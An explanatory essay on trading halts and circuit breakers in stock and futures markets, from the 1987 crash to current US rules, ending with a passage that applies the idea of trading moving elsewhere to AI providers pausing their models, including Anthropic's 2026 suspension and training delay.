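The buyer and seller of an S&P 500 future agree today on a level for the index at a later date. On that date they settle in cash, without delivering any shares. The seller pays the buyer the difference if the index is above the agreed level, and the buyer pays the seller if it is below. *The Random Walk of High Frequency Trading* (Aldrich, Heckenbach and Laughlin, 2014) gives the size of an E-mini S&P 500 contract as $50 times the index, so one contract covers $55,000 of shares when the index is at 1,100.

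Buying the future is much like buying the shares and holding them until that date, with two differences. The futures buyer can earn interest on the money in the meantime, but doesn't receive the shares' dividends. The fair price takes both into account:

**fair futures price = index × (1 + (r − d) × T)**

Here r is the yearly interest rate, d is the yearly dividend as a fraction of the share price, and T is the number of years until the contract expires. If the index is 1,100, interest is 5%, dividends are 2% and the contract expires in three months, the fair price is 1,108.25.

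If the future trades at only 1,100, a fund that owns the shares can sell $55,000 of them and buy one contract. Over three months it earns $687.50 in interest and gives up $275 in dividends. When it then buys the shares back, the gain or loss on the future offsets any change in their price, so the fund is $412.50 better off before trading costs.

Traders who do this are called index arbitrageurs. Their buying pushes the futures price up and their selling pushes share prices down, until the gap is too small to cover their costs, so heavy selling in one market soon spreads to the other.

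### The five-second pause on May 6, 2010

The Flash Crash did not halt the whole US stock market, though people sometimes remember it that way. The main index never fell far enough to trigger a market-wide halt. The E-mini paused for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., while shares kept trading.

According to the final report by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, a single seller played a large part in the crash. At 2:32 a fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge against a fall in shares it already owned. Its computer program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

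This rule made the program sell faster as the market became busier. After a minute in which 20,000 contracts traded, it would try to sell 1,800, and after a minute with 60,000, it would try to sell 5,400. But much of the extra volume came from high-frequency traders selling the same contracts back and forth to one another, so it wasn't a sign that more investors wanted to buy.

Arbitrageurs were among the buyers. As the E-mini became cheap, they bought it and at the same time sold S&P 500 ETFs or baskets of the shares in the index. For every 1,000 contracts they bought, they sold roughly $55 million of funds or shares. Their trades therefore moved selling from Chicago to the stock market while both were open.

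By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the bids left in the E-mini's order book were worth less than 1% of what they had been that morning. CME's system then stopped matching orders because the next trades could have pushed the price down too far. When trading resumed five seconds later, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

CME objected to the emphasis on the 75,000 contracts because the program had sold more than half of them while prices were recovering. The pause seems to have worked, but this is only one case, and the price might have turned then anyway. The pause also did little for individual shares and ETFs, whose worst trades mostly came afterward.

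### When the published index is out of date

Index arbitrage works only if traders know what the shares are worth now and can trade them at that price. When some of the shares are halted, traders can do neither.

Suppose an index closes at 1,000 on Friday, and bad news over the weekend makes every share in it worth 5% less. On Monday morning, shares that make up 20% of the index haven't started trading, so the published index still includes them at Friday's prices.

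| | Friday's close | Published on Monday | Actual value on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares that are trading | 800 | 760 | 760 |
| Halted shares | 200 | 200 | 190 |
| Whole index | 1,000 | 960 | 950 |
| Change | | −4% | −5% |

Leaving out interest and dividends, futures trade at 950 while the index stands at 960. The whole 10-point gap comes from the halted shares, which the index still counts at Friday's prices, and it disappears once they open at 190. Until then, futures seem too cheap and Chicago seems to be dragging the stock market down. An arbitrageur would like to buy futures at 950 and sell the shares for 960, but nobody can sell the halted shares at Friday's prices.

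The false gap equals the halted fraction of the index multiplied by the fall in share values. If 60% of the index is halted and shares are worth 10% less than on Friday, futures will seem too low by 6% of Friday's index.

A trader who buys futures and sells only the available shares is betting on the price at which the halted shares will open. If the trader sells the available shares for 760 points and buys futures at 950, the trade breaks even when the halted shares open 5% lower. If they open 17% lower, the index falls to 926 and the trader loses 24 points, or $1,200 on one E-mini contract.

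### October 19, 1987

On October 19, 1987, the Dow fell 22.6%, its largest one-day loss. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), or Brady Commission, found that 187 NYSE stocks, 8% of the total, did not open at or near 9:30 a.m., and 41 of them were still closed at 11:30.

These stocks included many of the largest, so the published indexes were badly out of date. Futures seemed to be trading at a record discount to shares. Before the opening, arbitrageurs had placed orders to sell $250 million of shares at the opening price, whatever it was, and they planned to buy futures afterward.

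The late shares then opened far below Friday's prices, roughly where the futures had been, so the apparent gap between the two had mostly not been real. The arbitrageurs who had sold shares because of it received much less than they expected and still had to buy their futures. They rushed to do so at about 10:50. Ten minutes later futures were more expensive than shares, and the stock market began an hour-long rally.

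The CFTC's *Final Report on Stock Index Futures and Cash Market Activity* (1988) used a substitute index, designed to reduce the effect of old prices, to find out how much of the discount was real. It found that old prices accounted for a significant part of the reported discount on the mornings of October 19 and 22, when that discount was most extreme.

Unopened shares can't explain the whole gap. In testimony on the crash, SEC chair Ruder (1988) said that futures, which normally trade slightly above the index, were below it almost continuously until October 28. According to *Arbitrage, Nontrading, and Stale Prices*, delayed openings account for only the first part of the gap. Later, the NYSE was so overloaded that incoming sales were still filling old buy orders, and even a heavily traded share's latest price could therefore be out of date. *Stock Market Crashes*, an article from the Federal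 Reserve Bank of Boston, also attributes the discount mainly to stale prices.

By the afternoon, part of the gap between futures and the index was real. The NYSE's automated order system was running so late that arbitrageurs could no longer rely on it, and many of them stopped trading after 2 p.m. They had been buying futures, and without them futures fell to 20 points below the index. S&P 500 futures ended the day down 29%.

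#### Did the selling start in Chicago?

Many people blamed futures for the crash, especially because of portfolio insurance, a strategy in which large funds limited their losses by selling futures as prices fell. On October 19, portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of futures and at least $1.7 billion of shares. The task force concluded that their futures sales had pushed down share prices through arbitrage.

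Miller, Hawke and colleagues (1988) disagreed in *Final Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, arguing that the selling had hit both markets at once and that futures only seemed to fall first because so many shares opened late. In their view, the futures market had eased selling pressure on the NYSE, since buyers in Chicago absorbed sales equal to 85 million shares, about 14% of the NYSE's volume that day. CME had appointed the committee, which may therefore have been inclined to defend futures, but the CFTC's substitute index supports the committee's point about late openings.

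The two accounts can be reconciled. Arbitrageurs bought about $1.7 billion of futures that day and sold the same value of shares, so that much selling moved from Chicago to New York. Most futures sales, however, were to buyers who did not offset their purchases by selling shares in New York.

### When Chicago stopped the next day

On October 20 the futures market closed while the stock market stayed open, which gives a rough test of whether sellers move from one to the other.

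The NYSE had barred brokers from using its automated system for index arbitrage for their own accounts. Futures opened 10% higher, then fell about 27% between 10:00 and 12:15. At their lowest they implied a Dow of about 1,400, while the actual Dow was still just above 1,700. At 12:15 CME suspended trading because trading in individual NYSE shares was being halted and there was a rumor that the whole exchange was about to close.

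Over the next 45 minutes the Dow rose 125 points. Futures reopened shortly after 1:00 at a 17-point discount, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour.

Shares came under less pressure during the suspension, even though futures sellers could have moved to the stock market. The task force gave several reasons. Many portfolio insurers had permission from their clients to sell futures but not shares. Buyers who wanted to own shares could no longer buy cheaper futures in Chicago instead. The suspension also removed the very low futures price, which had acted as a "billboard" that led investors to expect shares to fall further.

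Miller and colleagues thought the day's recovery owed more to companies' plans to buy back shares and the Federal Reserve's promise to support banks. This explains the rally that began at about 2:00 well, because several large companies had announced buybacks by then. It fits the earlier rally less well, because the Federal Reserve had made its promise at 8:15 a.m. and prices began to rise only when futures stopped trading. Still, one rise and one fall could easily have been a coincidence.

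A smaller index future on the Chicago Board of Trade kept trading during the suspension. Its price moved so sharply that the CFTC investigated possible manipulation, but the staff found no reasonable sign of any.

A longer closure might have had a different result. Fund managers told CFTC staff that they would have sold shares if they hadn't been able to use futures. A fund can't easily change its instructions in 50 minutes, but it can if it expects futures to be unavailable for weeks.

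### Four later stoppages

#### October 13, 1989

Almost two years later, shares fell when futures trading stopped. The NYSE halted trading in UAL, the parent of United Airlines, at 2:43 p.m. because of news that a buyout had lost its financing. According to the following Monday's Wall Street Journal report on the crash, speculators who couldn't sell UAL sold other possible takeover targets instead.

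At 3:07, S&P 500 futures reached a new 12-point limit, and CME temporarily stopped them from trading any lower. Selling continued on the NYSE. Some traders there complained that without futures they no longer knew which share prices to trust. The Dow finished down 190.58 points, or 6.9%.

Bad news about takeovers was still spreading, and shares might have fallen just as far with futures open, so the fall doesn't prove that sellers moved from futures to shares. The rise in 1987 doesn't prove that they stayed away either.

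#### August 24, 2015

After steep falls in China, the E-mini reached its 5% overnight limit before the New York opening. Brugler, Linton and colleagues (2018) mention in *The cross-sectional spillovers of single stock circuit breakers* that some commentators blamed overnight halts in futures for uncertainty about where shares would open.

Many NYSE shares then opened late, while ETFs that held them were already trading. One of the largest S&P 500 funds fell as much as 26%, although the published index was never down more than about 5.3%. Old prices kept the index a little too high, but they can't explain a gap of 20 percentage points. Dealers would normally have bought a fund this far below the value of its shares, but that morning they couldn't rely on share prices or hedge by selling shares that hadn't opened.

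Trading in the funds also halted repeatedly. *Intraday Rallies and Crashes* (Cui and Gozluklu, 2016) cites a count of 1,278 halts in 471 ETFs and shares that day. While a fund was halted, no one could correct its price by buying it.

#### March 2020

At the start of the coronavirus pandemic, E-mini futures reached the same 5% limit on several nights. Trading at the limit price was still allowed, but few people wanted to buy at a price they thought was too high, so futures prices no longer showed how much further the market had fallen.

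S&P 500 ETFs had no such limit in their early trading session, which began at 4 a.m. On March 16 the largest of them traded well below the level where futures were stuck. When the stock market opened, the S&P 500 fell about 8% almost immediately, setting off a market-wide halt. The drop was about three percentage points larger than futures had shown overnight.

Early trading in the fund was too thin to replace the E-mini for someone with billions of dollars to sell, but it gave investors a better indication of the price. CME later widened the overnight limit to 7%.

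#### November 28, 2025

A cooling failure at a data center near Chicago stopped CME's electronic trading for more than ten hours, including trading in futures on shares, government bonds and oil. Asian and European stock exchanges stayed open, and US ETFs traded in their early session. But some European brokers had to stop offering products that depended on CME's prices.

CME's futures resumed trading at 8:30 a.m. New York time, an hour before the US stock exchanges opened. The S&P 500 then rose about 0.5% in a shortened session. This was the day after Thanksgiving, when few Americans trade, and most of the outage was at night. The outage shows that other markets could manage without CME on a quiet day, but it is little evidence of how they would manage on a day like October 20, 1987.

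### When only one share halts

When a single share is halted, traders still have many substitutes, such as a competitor's shares. Researchers have found conflicting evidence on whether trading moves to them.

Cui and Gozluklu studied 54 halts in large US companies between June 2010 and March 2013. A price move of at least 10% within five minutes triggered each halt, which lasted five minutes. They excluded halts that followed official company announcements. They then looked for shares that speculators might trade together with the halted one, either because the two shares' unexplained price moves were correlated or because their prices had followed a similar path over the previous year.

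Trading in these 740 related shares was 27.5% above normal during the halts. Their volume and volatility both rose by about 14% compared with similar shares that had no such link. Bid-ask spreads didn't change significantly.

A rough calculation shows that this is very little leakage. In the five minutes before a halt, the share about to be halted traded at about 30 times its normal volume. If that share and each of 14 related shares (about the average number per halt in the study) normally trade $1 million in five minutes, a 14% increase across the related shares comes to about $2 million. If the halted share would otherwise have kept trading at $30 million every five minutes, the leakage rate is about 0.07.

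Even that may be too high, because volume in the related shares had already jumped before the halt began. Whatever caused the sudden price move could have made people trade them even without a halt. On the other hand, the study counts only a limited set of related shares and leaves out index futures and ETFs.

Brugler and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a halt from the effect of the price move that triggered it. They compared 169 halts on the London Stock Exchange in July and August 2011 with "near-halts", when a share had also moved a long way and came within 1% of its limit but kept trading.

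During actual halts, the volatility of the other shares on the exchange was lower by about half a standard deviation, and their spreads were slightly narrower. Trading volume didn't change significantly. The researchers suggest that halting a volatile share keeps its price swings from spreading to others.

The London result is better evidence about the effect of the halt itself, because it compares halts with near-halts. But it is an average across all the other shares in a sample of 600, so a shift into two or three close competitors would barely show up. Halts in London also end with an auction, which gives traders a reason to wait.

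News may also explain the difference. Brugler and colleagues describe an earlier study by Jiang, McInish and Upson of NYSE halts for company news or large order imbalances. During those halts, trading in related shares increased and became more expensive. When an airline is about to announce something important, investors have a reason to trade other airlines' shares even if its own shares keep trading.

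### Should both markets stop together?

Charles Morris, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, argued for coordinated halts in *Coordinating Circuit Breakers in Stock and Futures Markets* (1990). If only one market stops, people who still want to sell can go to the other, which then has to handle their orders without arbitrageurs. Halting both markets gives buyers time to arrive in each.

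The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms had reached a similar conclusion. It considered shares, futures and options to be one market, because the same large firms traded all of them and each market relied on the others' buyers. Portfolio insurers had treated futures as a separate pool of liquidity, and found on October 19 that they weren't. More recently, Aldrich and colleagues' model of very fast trading suggested that uncoordinated limits at different exchanges could contribute to a market failure, though they had to extrapolate well beyond normal trading to get this result.

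Miller and colleagues agreed that the markets worked worst when the link between them was broken, but they wanted to keep both markets open and remove the obstacles to arbitrage. A brief pause didn't worry them much, but they objected to narrow price limits that could stop futures from falling any further that day. They thought such limits would delay the return to a realistic price and encourage large investors to trade on foreign exchanges or through private dealers instead.

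Traders have also got around partial restrictions. In February 1988 the NYSE introduced a rule closing its automated system to index arbitrage on any day when the Dow moved more than 50 points. The rule was first triggered on April 6. Traders who had prepared for it sent their orders to the floor by hand, and one floor broker said the change had made things only "slightly less efficient".

The other argument for leaving one market open is that it can still supply a price, as futures did on the morning of October 19, 1987, and the S&P 500 fund did in March 2020.

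But an open market can also show a very misleading price. At midday on October 20, 1987, futures implied a Dow of 1,400, and the index later settled between 1,900 and 2,000. Portfolio insurers were selling futures regardless of price, and rumors that CME's clearinghouse might fail had frightened away buyers who could have corrected the price. Many other investors thought shares were cheap but weren't allowed to buy futures.

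## Rules that halt every venue together

Before June 2010, other US venues could keep trading a stock that one exchange had halted because of an order imbalance, as the SEC's *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers* explains. After the Flash Crash, US regulators approved rules that halt trading in a stock on every US venue at once when its price moves too far.

### Single-share pauses

The SEC approved the first of these rules on June 10, 2010, five weeks after the crash. Mary Schapiro said in the agency's press release that the rules would "ensure that all markets pause simultaneously" (SEC, 2010).

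If a share's price moved 10% or more within five minutes, its listing exchange had to pause trading for five minutes. According to the approval order in the Federal Register (2010), the listing exchange announced the pause by sending a special code over the consolidated tape, the shared data feed that reports trades from all venues. The other exchanges then had to stop trading the share, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, stopped dealers and dark pools from trading it.

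Twelve exchanges and FINRA did this without a new act of Congress by each adding a matching rule to their own rulebooks. An exchange has to follow its rules once the SEC has approved them.

Other venues normally waited for the listing exchange to reopen trading in the share. If the listing exchange had not done so ten minutes after the pause began, the other exchanges could resume trading without it.

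The pauses had large gaps at first. They covered only companies in the S&P 500, which left out the ETFs that had suffered most on May 6. In September 2010, the SEC extended them to the large companies in the Russell 1000 and to some ETFs. The pauses also applied only from 9:45 a.m. to 3:35 p.m. According to figures Credit Suisse sent the SEC, about 24% of the daily volume in S&P 500 shares traded outside those hours.

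The fund manager BlackRock thought a 10% trigger was too wide. It calculated that this trigger would have paused trading in 58 of the S&P 500 companies on May 6, compared with 309 for a 5% trigger.

A pause also began only after a trade at a price 10% away, so the rule couldn't prevent that trade. A single mistaken trade could halt trading in the share on every venue.

### Price bands

In April 2011, the exchanges and FINRA proposed a replacement, limit up-limit down, which uses price bands to block trades at extreme prices. The bands took effect in stages from April 2013, when the NYSE began to retire its liquidity replenishment points, and the SEC made them permanent in 2019.

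The reference price is the average price of a share's trades over the previous five minutes. The bands lie a fixed percentage above and below it. For shares above $3, the percentage is usually 5% if the company is in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000 and 10% otherwise. The operators of the shared data feeds calculate the bands and send them to every venue.

In the earlier example of 10,000 shares sold while the NYSE was slow, the price fell to $17.50. With a 5% band around a reference price of $19.60, no venue could have executed a trade below $18.62. The router would have sold 7,000 shares at an average of $19.24 and then run out of bids inside the band. The bids at $18.50, $18.30 and $17.50 could have stayed on the screen, but nobody could have traded against them.

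If the seller then offers the other 3,000 shares at $18.62, the stock enters a "limit state", which lasts up to 15 seconds. Normal trading continues if buyers take all the shares offered at that price or the seller cancels the order. Otherwise, according to an SEC notice, the listing exchange declares a five-minute pause in trading in the stock on all markets.

The 15 seconds give buyers time to respond, as the NYSE's slow mode was meant to do. The seller can't use that time to accept a lower price on another exchange.

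In some cases the listing exchange has to judge whether to declare a pause even though the 15-second clock hasn't started. If the best bid is $18.50 and the lowest offer is $18.80, for example, no trade is possible, but the clock doesn't start because nobody is offering shares at the band.

The reference price follows recent trades, so the bands move down as a share's price falls. They limit the speed of the decline but not its total size.

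The bands apply to private venues as well as exchanges. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), every trading center must have and enforce written procedures designed to comply with the limits.

### Market-wide halts

Exchanges introduced market-wide halts in 1988, after the 1987 crash. Under the original rules, trading stopped for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points (about 12% at the time) and for two hours if it fell 400 points.

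Because the limits were set in points, they became tighter in percentage terms as the Dow rose. On October 27, 1997, a 350-point fall, by then only 4.5%, halted the market at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed at 3:06, and the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. The exchanges then raised the limits to 10%, 20% and 30%.

The Dow fell about 9% on May 6, 2010, too little to reach those limits. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the first halt could not begin after 2:30 p.m.

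The current rules date from 2012 and are based on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. halts trading for at least 15 minutes, and each of these halts can happen only once a day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

No official has to decide whether to halt. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges and FINRA with advice from large trading firms, describes the process. From 9:30 a.m., the operator of one of the shared feeds receives a new index value every second. When the index is down 7%, the operator sends an alert, and each listing exchange then sends a halt message for every share it lists. In March 2020 this stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds, and options exchanges halted about 900,000 kinds of contract.

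CME does not receive those feeds. Its staff joined a conference call that the NYSE opened when a halt looked likely, and manually halted trading in index futures after hearing the announcement.

| Date in 2020 | 7% halt began | S&P 500's low for the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
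| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Quotes became steadier after trading resumed, and every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But the group's members run the system they were judging. Prices also often settle after an extreme move, and the group had no similar falls without a halt for comparison.

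The group found no sign of a magnet effect either. On March 11, for example, the index fell 6.07% but did not reach 7%. This is weak evidence, since three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening and gave traders little time to rush. SEC staff had thought that having the two limits so close together in 1997 might have added to the selling between the halts.

### August 22, 2013: Nasdaq stops its shares everywhere

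When only the NYSE halted trading in July 2015, most of its trading moved to other exchanges. Two years earlier, a technical failure at Nasdaq had stopped trading in Nasdaq-listed shares on every exchange for about three hours.

Nasdaq listed these shares and operated the shared data feed for them. That day NYSE Arca had trouble connecting to the feed and tried repeatedly. Each attempt produced more than 26,000 updates a second at each of the feed's ports, which could handle about 10,000. At 12:14 p.m. the feed stopped distributing prices.

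Other exchanges' computers still worked, and firms with direct connections could still have seen their prices, but investors who relied on the shared feed could not. Nasdaq therefore halted trading in all the shares it listed, and because this was a regulatory halt, other exchanges had to stop trading them too. Options on the shares also stopped trading. Some dark pools kept trading small amounts of the shares until about 1:15 p.m.

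Nasdaq said it had fixed the original fault within 30 minutes. It spent the rest of the halt testing the system and working with regulators and other firms to prepare a stable reopening. Trading resumed at 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close.

The Nasdaq Composite index stood at 3,631.17 throughout the halt and closed at 3,638.71, only 0.2% higher. Investors lost three hours of trading, but those who waited did not face a sudden drop when it resumed. It was a quiet August afternoon, so they might have fared worse on a day with important news.

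### What still leaks during a joint halt

When all US venues stop together, leakage means trading that moves to something the rules don't cover. Traders can still cancel orders on the halted exchanges.

#### Cancellations on March 9, 2020

During a market-wide halt, a stock's listing exchange collects orders for the reopening auction. Other exchanges that trade the stock do not add new orders to their active books, but some of them, including Nasdaq, NYSE Arca and IEX, still accept cancellations and publish the changes on their own data feeds.

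IEX counted the orders canceled on Nasdaq and Arca during the March 9 halt in shares listed elsewhere. Traders canceled orders throughout the halt, most heavily between 9:40:30 and 9:43:00. Because no shares changed hands, the cancellations did not add to the leakage rate, but they changed the prices visible on those exchanges.

The largest S&P 500 fund (ticker SPY) is listed on Arca. It last traded at $276.35 before the halt and reopened at $276.30. On Nasdaq, the gap between the fund's best bid and best offer widened from the usual one cent to between 50 cents and $1 as traders withdrew their orders.

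Vanguard's energy ETF, VDE, which is also listed on Arca, rose sharply instead, from $45.84 at its last trade before the halt to $54.00 when it reopened. As Arca's provisional auction price rose, sellers on Nasdaq could cancel offers that had become too cheap, but nobody could post a better bid. Two sell orders, at $46.46 and $48.35, stayed in Nasdaq's book until their owners canceled them around the time Arca reopened, which was before Nasdaq reopened.

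A fast trader can therefore leave an order in place and cancel it at the last moment. This is a small example from one thinly traded fund, but even a joint halt doesn't end at the same instant on every venue.

#### Substitutes outside the rules

In March 2020, CME stopped futures trading about a minute after each halt began, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. If all of them had been E-mini futures, they would have covered roughly $550 million of shares. CME let the trades stand, but options exchanges canceled about 5,000 trades that reached the data feed after the halts had begun.

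No rule requires trading in other substitutes to stop. Funds that track the S&P 500 trade on European exchanges, and some US companies' shares trade abroad. Banks can arrange index swaps privately, and a worried investor can turn to government bonds, gold or currencies. The working group did not measure how much trading moved to these markets.

Traders can also act outside the hours the rules cover. The 7% halt cannot begin before 9:30 a.m. On the four days in March 2020 when trading halted, SPY's trading volume before the opening was roughly five to nine times its January level.

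US exchanges planned to start overnight trading on December 6, 2026, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved temporary price bands for those hours. The bands usually run from 20% below the lower of the closing price and a 7:45 p.m. price to 20% above the higher of the two. If a share closes at $100 and is at $90 at 7:45 p.m., it can trade overnight between $72 and $120.

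Overnight trading has no automatic pauses, because the exchanges expect too few orders for a good reopening auction. A listing exchange can still declare a halt, which lasts for the rest of the night. The price bands end at 4 a.m. so prices can respond freely to company news, which often comes out before the market opens.

This gap is small for now. Overnight trading through brokers and banks made up 0.8% of all trading from April to June 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026).

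### What a joint halt costs

When the NYSE opened shares late, trades on other venues were expensive, but they helped everyone find the new price. A joint halt removes that source of information, so traders depend mainly on the provisional price in the listing exchange's auction.

Arca limited how far VDE's auction price could move and extended the auction three times to widen the limits. The fund reopened at 10:04:05, almost half an hour after the halt began. It traded for 16 seconds before it hit its price band and was halted again. With oil prices collapsing and then moving sharply, the delay may have prevented some bad trades, but it also kept investors from trading at a realistic price.

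To reduce this problem, CME changed its rules in October 2020 so that index futures resume ten minutes into a 15-minute halt. Share traders then have five minutes of futures prices to consult before their own market reopens.

Larry Harris, a finance professor at the University of Southern California, raised a different objection in 2010. Many traders on May 6 might have assumed that bad news had caused the fall. If trading had stopped, they might have added sell orders during the halt and prevented the quick recovery.

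Harris also argued that halts favor dominant exchanges, because traders send orders there to take part in the reopening auction. For example, during a market-wide halt, the NYSE group's exchanges forward market orders for shares listed elsewhere to the listing exchange and reject most other new orders, according to the NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024).

The listing exchange has also gained power over the restart. In 2010, other exchanges could resume trading after ten minutes without waiting for it. Now, after a market-wide halt, they wait for new price bands, which in practice are issued only once the listing exchange has reopened the share, so a problem reopening there delays trading on the other exchanges.

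### Are the rules necessary?

European traders often stop trading without being told to, as they did on rival venues when Xetra was interrupted. A formal joint halt would have done little except block the remaining trades, some of which may have been urgent.

Exchanges have mixed views on coordinating halts. For *Circuit Breakers*, Clapham, Gomber and colleagues surveyed 44 trading venues worldwide in 2016. Of the 29 that answered the question, 20 favored coordination, but only 32% of those with circuit breakers already coordinated halts with other venues. In a later survey by the World Federation of Exchanges, no respondent considered coordination across venues or countries a priority. Most venues in the 2016 survey were established exchanges, which have less to fear from an uncoordinated halt if trading on smaller rivals mostly stops anyway.

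Relying on traders to stop voluntarily would be risky in the United States, where they switched exchanges in 2015. Voluntary stopping also leaves some people still trading, which a joint halt would prevent. On May 6, 2010, many buyers withdrew on their own, but market orders to sell kept arriving, and some traded at one cent.

### What makes a joint halt possible

US venues can't simply opt out of the price bands. The law lets the SEC approve joint plans that bind the exchanges, and FINRA's rules cover brokers and dark pools. A new exchange has to join the price-band plan before it can compete, and the SEC made joining a condition when it approved the Texas Stock Exchange in September 2025.

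The venues also need a common signal. Price bands and halt messages travel over shared data feeds, so an exchange in New Jersey and a dealer in Chicago can stop for the same reason at almost the same time. The SEC requires exchanges to comply with the plans that govern those feeds. The failure of one of these feeds caused the halt on August 22, 2013.

The SEC has authority over all the US stock exchanges and FINRA, but not the same authority over CME's index futures, which the CFTC regulates. CME coordinates through its own rules and a telephone call, which stopped futures trading within about a minute. Exchanges in London and Frankfurt answer to other governments, and a US halt message does not oblige them to stop.

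## If one AI provider pauses alone

Unlike US exchanges, AI companies have no rule that makes them all stop together, so if one pauses, its rivals can carry on.

The effect depends on what the company pauses. If it stops serving a model, its users have to wait, give up or switch to another provider, much like sellers at a halted exchange. If it only delays building its next model, customers can stay with its current models, but rivals may use the time to get ahead.

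### Software that switches providers

Most business software that uses an AI model reaches it over the internet. The software sends the provider a request, such as a contract to summarize, and gets an answer back. Developers can connect their software directly to one provider or use a gateway, such as OpenRouter or LiteLLM, that accepts requests in one format and can pass them on to many providers.

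The developer gives the gateway a list of models in order of preference. If the first provider returns an error or doesn't answer within a set time, the gateway sends the same request to the next model on the list. After repeated failures, the gateway can skip the first provider for a while before trying it again. Programmers call this a circuit breaker, but it works more like the self-help exception that lets US exchanges ignore another exchange that has stopped responding.

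A gateway resembles an order router, but the AI models it chooses between are not interchangeable. A share bought on Nasdaq is identical to one bought on the NYSE, so a router only has to compare prices and the chance that the order will be filled. Two AI models can answer the same request differently, so a gateway can send the request to a second provider in milliseconds but can't ensure that the answer is as good.

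A second provider also doesn't help if both fail together. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. Xetra and the German futures exchange failed together in 2020 for a similar reason.

### What holds users back

A broker can redirect an order with almost no effort or expense, but AI customers often can't switch providers so easily. A hospital may have an agreement that lets one provider process patient records, and it can't send them to another until lawyers have approved a second agreement. A company may also have paid its provider for a year in advance.

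Many customers have also spent months adjusting their instructions and tests to one model. Suppose a team needs 40 hours of work to adapt to a rival's model and loses eight hours of work each day it has no model. Switching saves time only if the pause lasts more than five days. The leakage rate for AI should therefore rise with the length of a pause, whereas the length of a halt mattered much less in stock markets.

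The rivals also need enough computer chips to answer the extra requests. On June 4, 2024, ChatGPT went down for several hours, and two rivals, Claude and Perplexity, had trouble the same day. Users switching from ChatGPT may have overloaded them, but the failures could have been unrelated.

In this invented example, provider A answers 400 million requests a day, 150 million of them with its newest model. Its rivals together answer 600 million and have enough chips for 680 million. The table compares A withdrawing its newest model with A stopping completely.

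| Millions of requests a day | Newest model withdrawn | Whole service stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that lose their model | 150 | 400 |
| Answered by A's older models | 90 | 0 |
| Sent to rivals | 45 | 300 |
| Answered by rivals | 45 | 80 |
| Not answered by anyone | 15 | 320 |
| Reduction at A | 60 | 400 |
| Leakage rate | 0.75 | 0.2 |

When A withdraws only its newest model, most users switch to its older ones, which can run on the same chips. A loses just 60 million requests, and 45 million of them go to rivals. The leakage rate is high, but total use falls by only 1.5%.

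When A stops completely, its customers send 300 million requests to rivals that have room for only 80 million. The rate is much lower, and total use falls by 32%. A large provider's pause can therefore be more effective at first than a small provider's, because rivals lack the capacity to replace it. This advantage shrinks as rivals add chips. If they expanded their capacity to 800 million requests a day, the rate would rise to 0.5.

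As with share sales at poor prices, a worse answer from a rival still counts in full toward the rate.

### Nineteen days without Anthropic's best models

The closest thing to a real test came in June 2026. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Mythos 5 to a limited group of customers and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. Asia Times reports that Anthropic suspended access to both on June 12, three days after their release, because a US government directive barred anyone who is not a US national from using them. The Commerce Department issued the directive under its export control powers. Access returned on July 1.

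The directive left Americans free to use the models, but Anthropic took them away from everyone. Customers could go back to an older Claude model, use a rival's model or do without.

Most Fable 5 customers probably went back to an older Claude model. They had been using one three days earlier, so their instructions and tests still worked, and a developer could often switch back by changing only the model name in the software. Few companies would have had time to build anything that only Fable 5 could do. If this is right, total use of Anthropic's models fell little and its rivals had little to gain. Customers would find it much harder to give up a model they had relied on for a year.

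Spending data offer a little evidence about Anthropic's position just before the withdrawal. *Despite the Trump Administration's Scheming, Anthropic's AI Sales Only Grow* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian article, describes figures from Ramp, a company that handles business payments. In those figures, Anthropic had a larger share of business spending on AI at the end of May than OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for the first time.

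Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, expected the ban to help Anthropic. The company's best month for winning business customers had been the month the Defense Department labeled it a supply chain risk. A ban can make a model seem unusually powerful, and customers drawn by that may stay and use the older models. But Anthropic was already growing quickly, so a record month doesn't show that the label caused the growth.

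The figures end before the withdrawal, so they don't show how much use moved to rivals, how much moved to older Claude models and how much stopped. Spending figures for June would show this only partly, because many customers pay a fixed monthly fee whichever model they use.

Gateway records would be better because they could show, for each customer who used Fable 5 on June 11, where the same kind of request went on June 13. But they would probably overstate the leakage rate for customers in general, because people who use a gateway have already made switching easy.

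The government pulled Anthropic's best models for about twenty days and then limited access to those of OpenAI, the most obvious alternative, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, an industry newsletter (Parekh, 2026). Someone who wanted the most capable model available could not count on finding it at a rival for long.

### Anthropic delays its next model

In November 2026 Anthropic paused again, this time by choice. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the decision on November 30 in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

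The company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers then use post-training to teach it to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse some requests.

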